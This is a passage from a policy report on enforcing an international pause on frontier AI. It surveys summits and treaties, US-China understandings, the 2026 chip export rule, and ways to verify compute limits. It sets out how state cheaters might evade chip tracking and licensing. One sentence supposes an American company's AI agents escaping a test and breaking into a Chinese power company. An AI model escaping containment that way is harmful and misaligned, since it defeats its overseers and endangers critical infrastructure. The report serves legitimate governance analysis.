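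A race can also begin with a mistake. Scientists started the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. By then the project had other purposes, and the American bomb soon gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own. Similarly, if Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing to superintelligence and speeds up in response, Beijing may decide that it has to race too.

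Trying to get further ahead before slowing down carries a similar risk. Export controls and tighter security would give the United States more time to respond to a secret Chinese advance. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But China would have less reason to keep a pause if it expected the larger American lead to reduce its share of any future power. Proposing a pause on equal terms that left China free to spread the AI it already has might therefore reveal more about Chinese aims than another comparison of test scores.

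## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

No international agreement limits what an AI company may train. Governments have signed one treaty on AI and human rights and several declarations about the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Most of these agreements impose no legal duties, and none sets a penalty.

| Instrument | Who joined | Legal force and status | Reach over companies and state funds | After a breach |
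|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Not binding | None | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Zhipu and G42 | Voluntary; companies apply them themselves | The companies that signed; no state funds | Public criticism |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed by the EU, UK, US, Canada, Japan and others | Binding once in force; still short of ratifications at the start of 2026 | Companies through national law; investment not covered | Talks between members |
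| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | All 193 UN members | Not binding; review due in 2027 | Companies may endorse it | Nothing |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Not binding | None | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Advisory; review in 2027 or 2028 | Companies can take part | Nothing |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Not binding | None | Nothing |
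| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | G20 members | Not binding; leaders due to meet in December | None | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Political promise; details unpublished | Only through each government | Nothing announced |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Spoken; no agreed text | None announced | Nothing announced |

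### The AI summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to keep studying the risks together, but set no limit on development.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a conditional pause. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included the leading American developers, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by a senior official. But each company chose its own threshold and would judge for itself whether a model had crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its separate promise to pause, and governments had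 no procedure for asking whether it was still keeping its Seoul promise.

Later summits attracted more countries but required less of them. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, and Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The name had also changed, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to India's AI Impact Summit.

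### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under President Biden, but China and the UAE did not. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

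Each member has to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can apply the same rules or choose different measures to deal with the risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development until a system is available for use, so a company could normally train a frontier model of any size without the convention applying.

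The convention requires each member to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, which might include some kinds of mass surveillance. A member that considers these measures and decides against them has still met the requirement.

The treaty would do little to restrain sovereign investors either. Norway signed it, and a public body manages its sovereign wealth fund, but the convention governs what people do with AI systems, not who buys shares in the developers. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any member can leave on about three months' notice.

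### The United Nations

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, promising to cooperate more on AI. To continue this work, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and governments discuss AI at the Dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's membership.

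The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, Stokel-Walker reports. The panel presented its first report there. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both bodies, says their next review will come in 2027 or 2028 and could give them "more teeth" to work on common principles. A developer could finish several generations of models before that review.

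Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN focus more narrowly on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country does not have to build its own monitoring system. This would help the governments of countries with no frontier AI developer, which now learn about incidents mainly from companies and journalists.

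On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, had told the Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone. That meeting ended without a decision. The Council has the legal power to order a halt, but a briefing does not commit its members to anything.

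Oweke complains that the companies keep asking governments to act together on safety but have failed to participate meaningfully in UN discussions of it. He adds that any government can propose a resolution in the General Assembly without waiting for the reviews. The United States introduced the Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, and China introduced another soon afterwards. A resolution on a pause would not bind anyone, but it would show which governments were willing to support a pause publicly.

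### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but did not agree on any limits. Asia Times (2026) cites a Reuters report from 21 July 2026 that the Trump administration was planning its own dialogue with China. Four days before that report, at a conference in Shanghai, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing countries. Chinese commentators claimed that the US wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead.

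Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. He urged Trump to adopt safeguards, but Trump resisted, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two still agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel that weekend, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

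Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to it. China's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but a pause agreement would need both governments to define the systems it covered in the same way.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel, or what it would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline let leaders explain events that might otherwise have looked like an attack, though it did not limit any weapons. The AI channel could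 let leaders explain AI incidents in the same way. For example, if an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the US government had sent them.

A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. Governments also can't pass on warnings they haven't received. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia's government about the break-in at its health portal. If Washington had to wait that long to learn of an incident, it could not warn Beijing in the meantime.

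The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. Sharing test methods could eventually help with a conditional pause, because the two governments would have to agree on which test results should make developers stop. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

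Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year.

### What happened to the guardrails?

News reports from Shenzhen said the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an NBC interview with Trump. He said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

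In contrast, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not report any agreement on guardrails. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry recorded Trump's support for cooperating on super intelligence but did not describe a specific safety mechanism.

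| Subject | American officials | Chinese official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Announced in September | Announced in September |
| Guardrails | Trump says that he and Xi agreed to create some | Xi calls for coordination on safety; no guardrails reported |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen |
| Military decisions | Bessent says that the presidents agreed to involve humans | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen |

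The Chinese government published its account on the day of the meeting, before the United States did, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them, or how the two countries would apply them.

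The agreement Trump described may be real, since Xi's call for coordination is compatible with wanting some guardrails, and leaders often agree on an idea before their officials write anything down. But Trump said that they had not defined it, so we can safely conclude only that both presidents are willing to negotiate. They have had less trouble agreeing on a text about nuclear weapons. On the same day in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin signed up to a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

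### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced another understanding from Shenzhen in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

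Bessent's two phrases could mean very different things. If humans must be involved in any decision, the rule might cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile. If it covers only major actions, a swarm of small drones might be allowed to choose its own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders would find it very hard to monitor, because an officer who studies a target presses the same button as one who approves whatever the computer suggests.

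Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He worries that under wartime pressure, commanders on either side will come to rely on AI's advice unless the limits are clear. The understanding may still help without inspections because, as Amir argued, such a rule protects the country that follows it. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

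Neither understanding would slow AI development. A developer could still train a far more capable model and sell it to either army, as long as a person approved the final order.

### Do any of these governments want to slow down?

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. His remarks don't necessarily rule out joint guardrails with Xi, because he objects to rules from an international body, and a deal with Xi would leave him in charge of carrying it out on the American side. But a pause would stifle AI by design, and he has given no sign that his guardrails would go that far.

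Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some members of Congress disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants an urgent pause on advanced AI and said in November that it "can't wait until 2027".

On 20 November Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. He did not present this as a safety measure, and it would cause problems for projects such as Stargate UAE. But if he carried it out, more of the world's computing power would be in the United States, where a pause would be easier to enforce.

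Beijing supports international rules for AI in general. At the July conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. But in the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, he asked for human control, not slower development. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, the state-run Global Times called it a plan to hold China back. Chinese officials also objected to the chip restrictions that Washington announced three days before the summit. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times (2026) that the United States would have to address the damage the restrictions had done.

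Chinese suspicion is understandable. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage AI's risks together while the US keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same. If a pause froze that advantage, China would need something in return for agreeing to it.

The European Union has gone furthest in supporting the companies that want to slow down, although Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's September invitation offered them only talks. Her officials were divided between safety and growth. Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* describes how she had gathered them outside Brussels to prepare a speech on the EU's priorities. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Siemens chairman who advises her on AI, explained how Europe could profit from the technology, while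 others raised the dangers. The EU has also postponed some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not the Commission's powers over frontier models.

### The G20

The G20 brings together 19 large countries, the EU and the African Union. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and used it to discourage new international institutions for AI. Before technology ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said Washington would ask the other members not to create any, Stan reports. Canada wanted more emphasis on public trust and safety.

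G20 ministers agreed on a statement covering innovation, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They also adopted the Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to invest in research and help companies bring new technology to market. G20 statements are not binding, but Stan argues that national regulators cite their wording when deciding what they are allowed to do. A G20 consensus against new institutions could therefore make it harder to create the inspection bodies that a pause would need.

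G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the US government expects delegations from 34 countries. In late November, negotiators were still arguing over the final declaration, mainly because the United States wanted to rewrite the rules of world trade. Осколкова's *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (2026) reports that they have scheduled a last round of talks for 11 and 12 December. AI is on the agenda as a source of growth, as NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) explains. An announcement about AI guardrails is more likely to come from the fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, which officials expect to happen in Miami, than from the G20 declaration.

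### Which of the five functions exist?

Governments have not yet set a rule for pausing AI. The Seoul commitments come closest, but they let each company write its own rule. The understanding on military decisions covers the use of AI, and its two versions would permit different weapons.

The United States and China already have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier AI developers, but none of the international AI agreements so far obliges either government to use it to stop a training run. The Council of Europe's AI convention will require its parties to regulate some uses of AI once it is in force, but it exempts most research.

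Governments have made a small start on detecting violations. The incident channel could carry news of an accident within hours, and officials could later use it to announce large training runs in advance, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile tests. But a government that was cheating would not report its violations, and the agreement provides no inspectors to find them.

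Nobody is responsible for judging breaches. The UN's scientific panel can assess the general evidence about dangerous models, but it cannot investigate a particular company or government.

The agreements do not let anyone penalize a violator either. The United States can refuse to sell China advanced chips, which is a powerful penalty, but it is already doing so. If the restrictions stay in place however China behaves, they give Beijing no reason to keep a promise to pause. Washington could use them to enforce a pause only by offering to relax them while China complied, but Trump said after Shenzhen that he would be willing to sell China no chips at all.

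## Could chip controls and inspections do the work of a central authority?

Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs, and their governments can forbid them to sell. Chip controls therefore give those governments leverage over foreign AI developers that no treaty provides. Inspections would have to cover the chips already sold, because these keep working after a supplier cuts off the buyer, and the supplier usually can't tell what the buyer is computing with them.

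### From a Dutch machine to a data centre

To make a chip, a factory uses a lithography machine to project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory then etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print with it. Each machine costs well over $150 million.

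Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but has no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips and joins them to fast memory, mostly from South Korea. Other manufacturers build the chips into servers for data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names only three suppliers of chip-design software and four makers of cutting-edge chips.

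| Step | Main companies | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States; China |
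| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, SpaceX; Alibaba | United States; China |

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew the licence ASML needed to send an EUV machine to China, and it has not let ASML send one since. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines, which need more steps and produce more faulty chips.

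### How an American licence reaches a buyer abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims control over some goods made entirely abroad if their manufacturers used American technology or equipment. In 2020 Washington extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

American controls can also apply to a chip after its sale. A server might go from Taiwan to a dealer in Singapore, then to a data centre in Malaysia, and each transfer can require American permission. US officials can't raid the Malaysian site, but they can put its owner on the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from controlled American goods. An operator that wants next year's chips therefore has good reason to obey.

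For several years Chinese companies got around these controls by renting time on chips they could not buy, apparently in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as the United States restricted sales to China.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect three days later.

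Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies based in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 Nvidia chips more advanced than the H100.

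An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among linked sites or renting through a middleman, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If it buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

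The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks dealers are more likely to divert them. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to the UAE also need one, unless every company involved is preapproved.

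American companies are largely exempt in the five new countries. A company headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had lobbied for a law to extend its authority. BIS now claims that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although some companies had built data centres for that purpose.

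The same rule formally repealed a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences to export the parameters of some advanced models. The government had never enforced that regulation, but a pause might have needed a similar requirement.

### Whose power is it?

The rule does not slow American developers. OpenAI could put 160,000 chips in Malaysia and use them to train the most dangerous model it could build, as long as its suppliers filed their reports. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the rule will help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

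China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of applying its laws to other countries' trade (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen but did not settle the dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

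China also controls materials that the United States needs. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment. But on 24 November it extended a pause in its own restrictions on gallium and other minerals, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Trump had lobbied for the return of Jensen Huang, who opposes chip controls and had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month. Chinese officials seem to be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

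The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that new Chinese decrees let the authorities seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls. A manufacturer with business in both the United States and China might then be punished whichever government it obeyed.

No other government could easily use chip controls against the United States. The Netherlands could stop ASML's exports and Taiwan could stop TSMC's, but ASML depends on American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons. The chips already in American data centres would also keep running. So export controls can punish a country for ignoring a pause only if the United States supports the pause and is keeping to it.

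The dispute also makes an agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the dispute may affect the two governments' first dialogue on AI safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests that the United States could offer chips in return for inspections. If it could check how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

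### What could an inspector find?

The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size and length:

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

$C$ is the total number of FLOP, $r$ is the useful FLOP per second from each chip, and $t$ is the time in seconds. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second during training. The table assumes that each chip cost $30,000 when new and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

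| | Smaller run | Very large run |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Length | 30 days | 90 days |
| H100 chips | About 960 | About 160,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $29 million | $4.8 billion |
| Electricity | 1.3 megawatts | 220 megawatts |

The smaller run is far easier to hide. Its chips would fit in a warehouse and use as much electricity as about a thousand American homes. The larger run would use as much as a medium-sized city, and its substation and cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images.

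A cheater could use fewer chips for longer, but this soon becomes impractical. Ten thousand H100s would take about four years to complete the larger run. The 750 that a Chinese company can still rent under the November rule would take about 53 years, although they could complete the smaller run in 39 days.

The larger run would be easiest to hide in a known data centre, disguised as ordinary work for customers. Inspectors therefore have to find secret chips and check what the declared ones are doing.

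| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Chips that go missing after manufacture or sale | Inspectors could start counting now | Misses chips that never entered the register |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Available now | Small sites look ordinary |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, undeclared equipment | Ready if governments allow access | Exposes secrets |
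| Location checks on chips | Chips moved to another country | Needs more secure chips or an added processor | A stolen key can fake the location |
| Devices that monitor chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Months to several years of development | Tampering; hard technical problems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Ready now | People may lie or stay loyal |
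| Checks on research | Forbidden experiments and new training methods | Ranges from ready to years away | Many experiments need very few chips |

### Finding the chips

A chip register would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and every time it changed hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. These inspections need no new technology, but every country with many chips would have to let inspectors in.

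Baker and colleagues would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a violator could spread them over many small sites. A run that needs 160,000 chips could in principle use 32 sites with 5,000 each. Satellite images would still help find the largest sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. Power records could reveal a warehouse that suddenly used far more electricity than its neighbours, but a state running a secret project could falsify its own power company's records.

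A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but not closer. However, someone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the servers and move the real chip anywhere.

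Buyers also have to trust whoever designed the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. If the United States alone imposed a location check, Chinese demand for Huawei's chips would probably increase.

### Checking what known chips are doing

The simplest approach is compute accounting, in which an operator shows that its chips had too little spare time for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 200,000 H100s. In 90 days they provide 432 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 347 million. If the operator can account for just over 85 million chip-hours, or about 20 per cent, too few remain for the run.

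If the operator could spread a forbidden run across unexplained hours over a year, however, it would have to account for about 80 per cent of the site's time. A lower limit would also require much more intrusive inspection. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would need only 694,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to explain more than 99.8 per cent of each 90-day period.

Inspectors could check the operator's account by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. If 1 per cent of the pieces were false, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the same program gives recognisably the same result each time, which is difficult to arrange. The inspectors would also need a computing centre that both countries trusted with their programs and data, which Scher and Thiergart call a "tall order".

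Other methods rely on devices outside the chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and check whether it matched the declared work. Power meters and similar sensors would estimate how much computing a site was doing. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing data centres, but several technical problems remain unsolved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could distinguish training from other work if a government tried to disguise the training.

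A simpler device could slow the connections between groups of chips. In one design, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves, but their link to other groups is only fast enough to send answers to customers, and too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Engineers could probably develop this in less than a year, but researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections. Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

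### Asking the people involved

A secret frontier project needs engineers, suppliers and security guards, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

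Inspectors could also interview researchers and compare their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Both methods could begin now at little cost, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened their relatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, kept its secrets for years despite its enormous staff.

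Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, only one in 64 would escape all six. But a government determined to cheat would try to defeat them together, for instance by running the project on undeclared chips with a small, closely watched staff. The devices would then detect nothing, so detection would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

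### Checking research itself

Limits on training runs don't stop AI research, so Scher looks at how governments could verify a ban on some of it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 methods, including search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, though he admits that lie detectors are unreliable.

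Declared developers would be the easiest to check. Inspectors could work full-time inside each company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not have to see the rest. Groups of employees from different departments could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was going on. These statements would cost almost nothing, but they would not stop a company that was good at cheating.

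Secret laboratories are much harder to find. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

His best idea for dealing with such laboratories is to watch for their results. A method that works in a small experiment often fails at a larger scale, so a cheat would eventually want to test it on thousands of chips. Inspectors who reviewed all training on the large declared clusters could look for methods that nobody had published or registered. The cheat would then have to leave the new method unused or build a large secret cluster, which is easier to find than a laboratory.

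Secret projects may also come to depend less on human researchers. Scher thinks that at most tens of thousands of people could contribute significantly to frontier AI research, which is few enough to monitor. If AI systems learned to do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and no longer the staff who might report it.

### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods into a proposal called the Compute Pause Button. Governments would set a computing limit, track the chips and control their sale, and the chips themselves would block computation above the limit.

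They expect offline licensing to be ready soonest, and say manufacturers could add it to existing chips with a software update within a year. Each chip would be licensed to perform a certain number of operations, then stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. An H100 with a licence for 10²¹ FLOP, for example, would need another after about 29 days of training. By refusing renewals, an authority could halt every licensed chip within about a month, even at sites with no internet connection. But a well-funded cheat might remove the update or forge a licence.

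A limit on each chip can't distinguish a large training run from ordinary use. In the 5 × 10²⁶-operation run, each of the 160,000 chips performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months. A chip running a chatbot for customers could perform just as many in that time. The pause button therefore also needs a way to detect that many chips are training the same model.

One proposal is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that can disable the chip if someone opens it. As chips passed results to one another, the processors would attach receipts showing how much computation had produced each result. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, and the processors could stop the run before it crossed the limit. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect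 several years of research.

Somebody would still have to issue the licences. A single organisation doing this would have much of the power of a central authority, including the power to shut down AI systems used by hospitals and banks by refusing to renew their licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if the United States and China both had to approve a shutdown, either could block it to protect its own cheating, and if both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Governments could use chip controls to enforce a pause, but they would still have to agree on who decides to impose one.

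### Better methods and open-weight models

A fixed computing limit gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in about six years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Fewer than a thousand chips could then train a model that now takes 160,000.

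Progress would probably slow during a pause. Some of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so researchers restricted to small experiments would struggle to find and test them. Scher guesses that a ban on the research would cut effort on it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Even if the rate of progress only halved, the six years would become twelve.

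Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly lower the limit, based on tests of how much capability developers were getting from each unit of computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection. Scher would restrict the research as well, so that the limit would not have to fall as quickly.

Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before a pause could keep improving it, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones. The receipts in the pause-button proposal could also count a model's earlier training, but only if the model came with receipts, and copies already in circulation would have none.

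Scher considers letting chips run only approved models, but notes that similar systems to stop people copying films and music have a poor record. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so some unregistered chips would be enough to evade the rule. He would therefore also restrict the release of model parameters and improve security at AI companies, though these measures would only affect future models.

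### Chips outside the system

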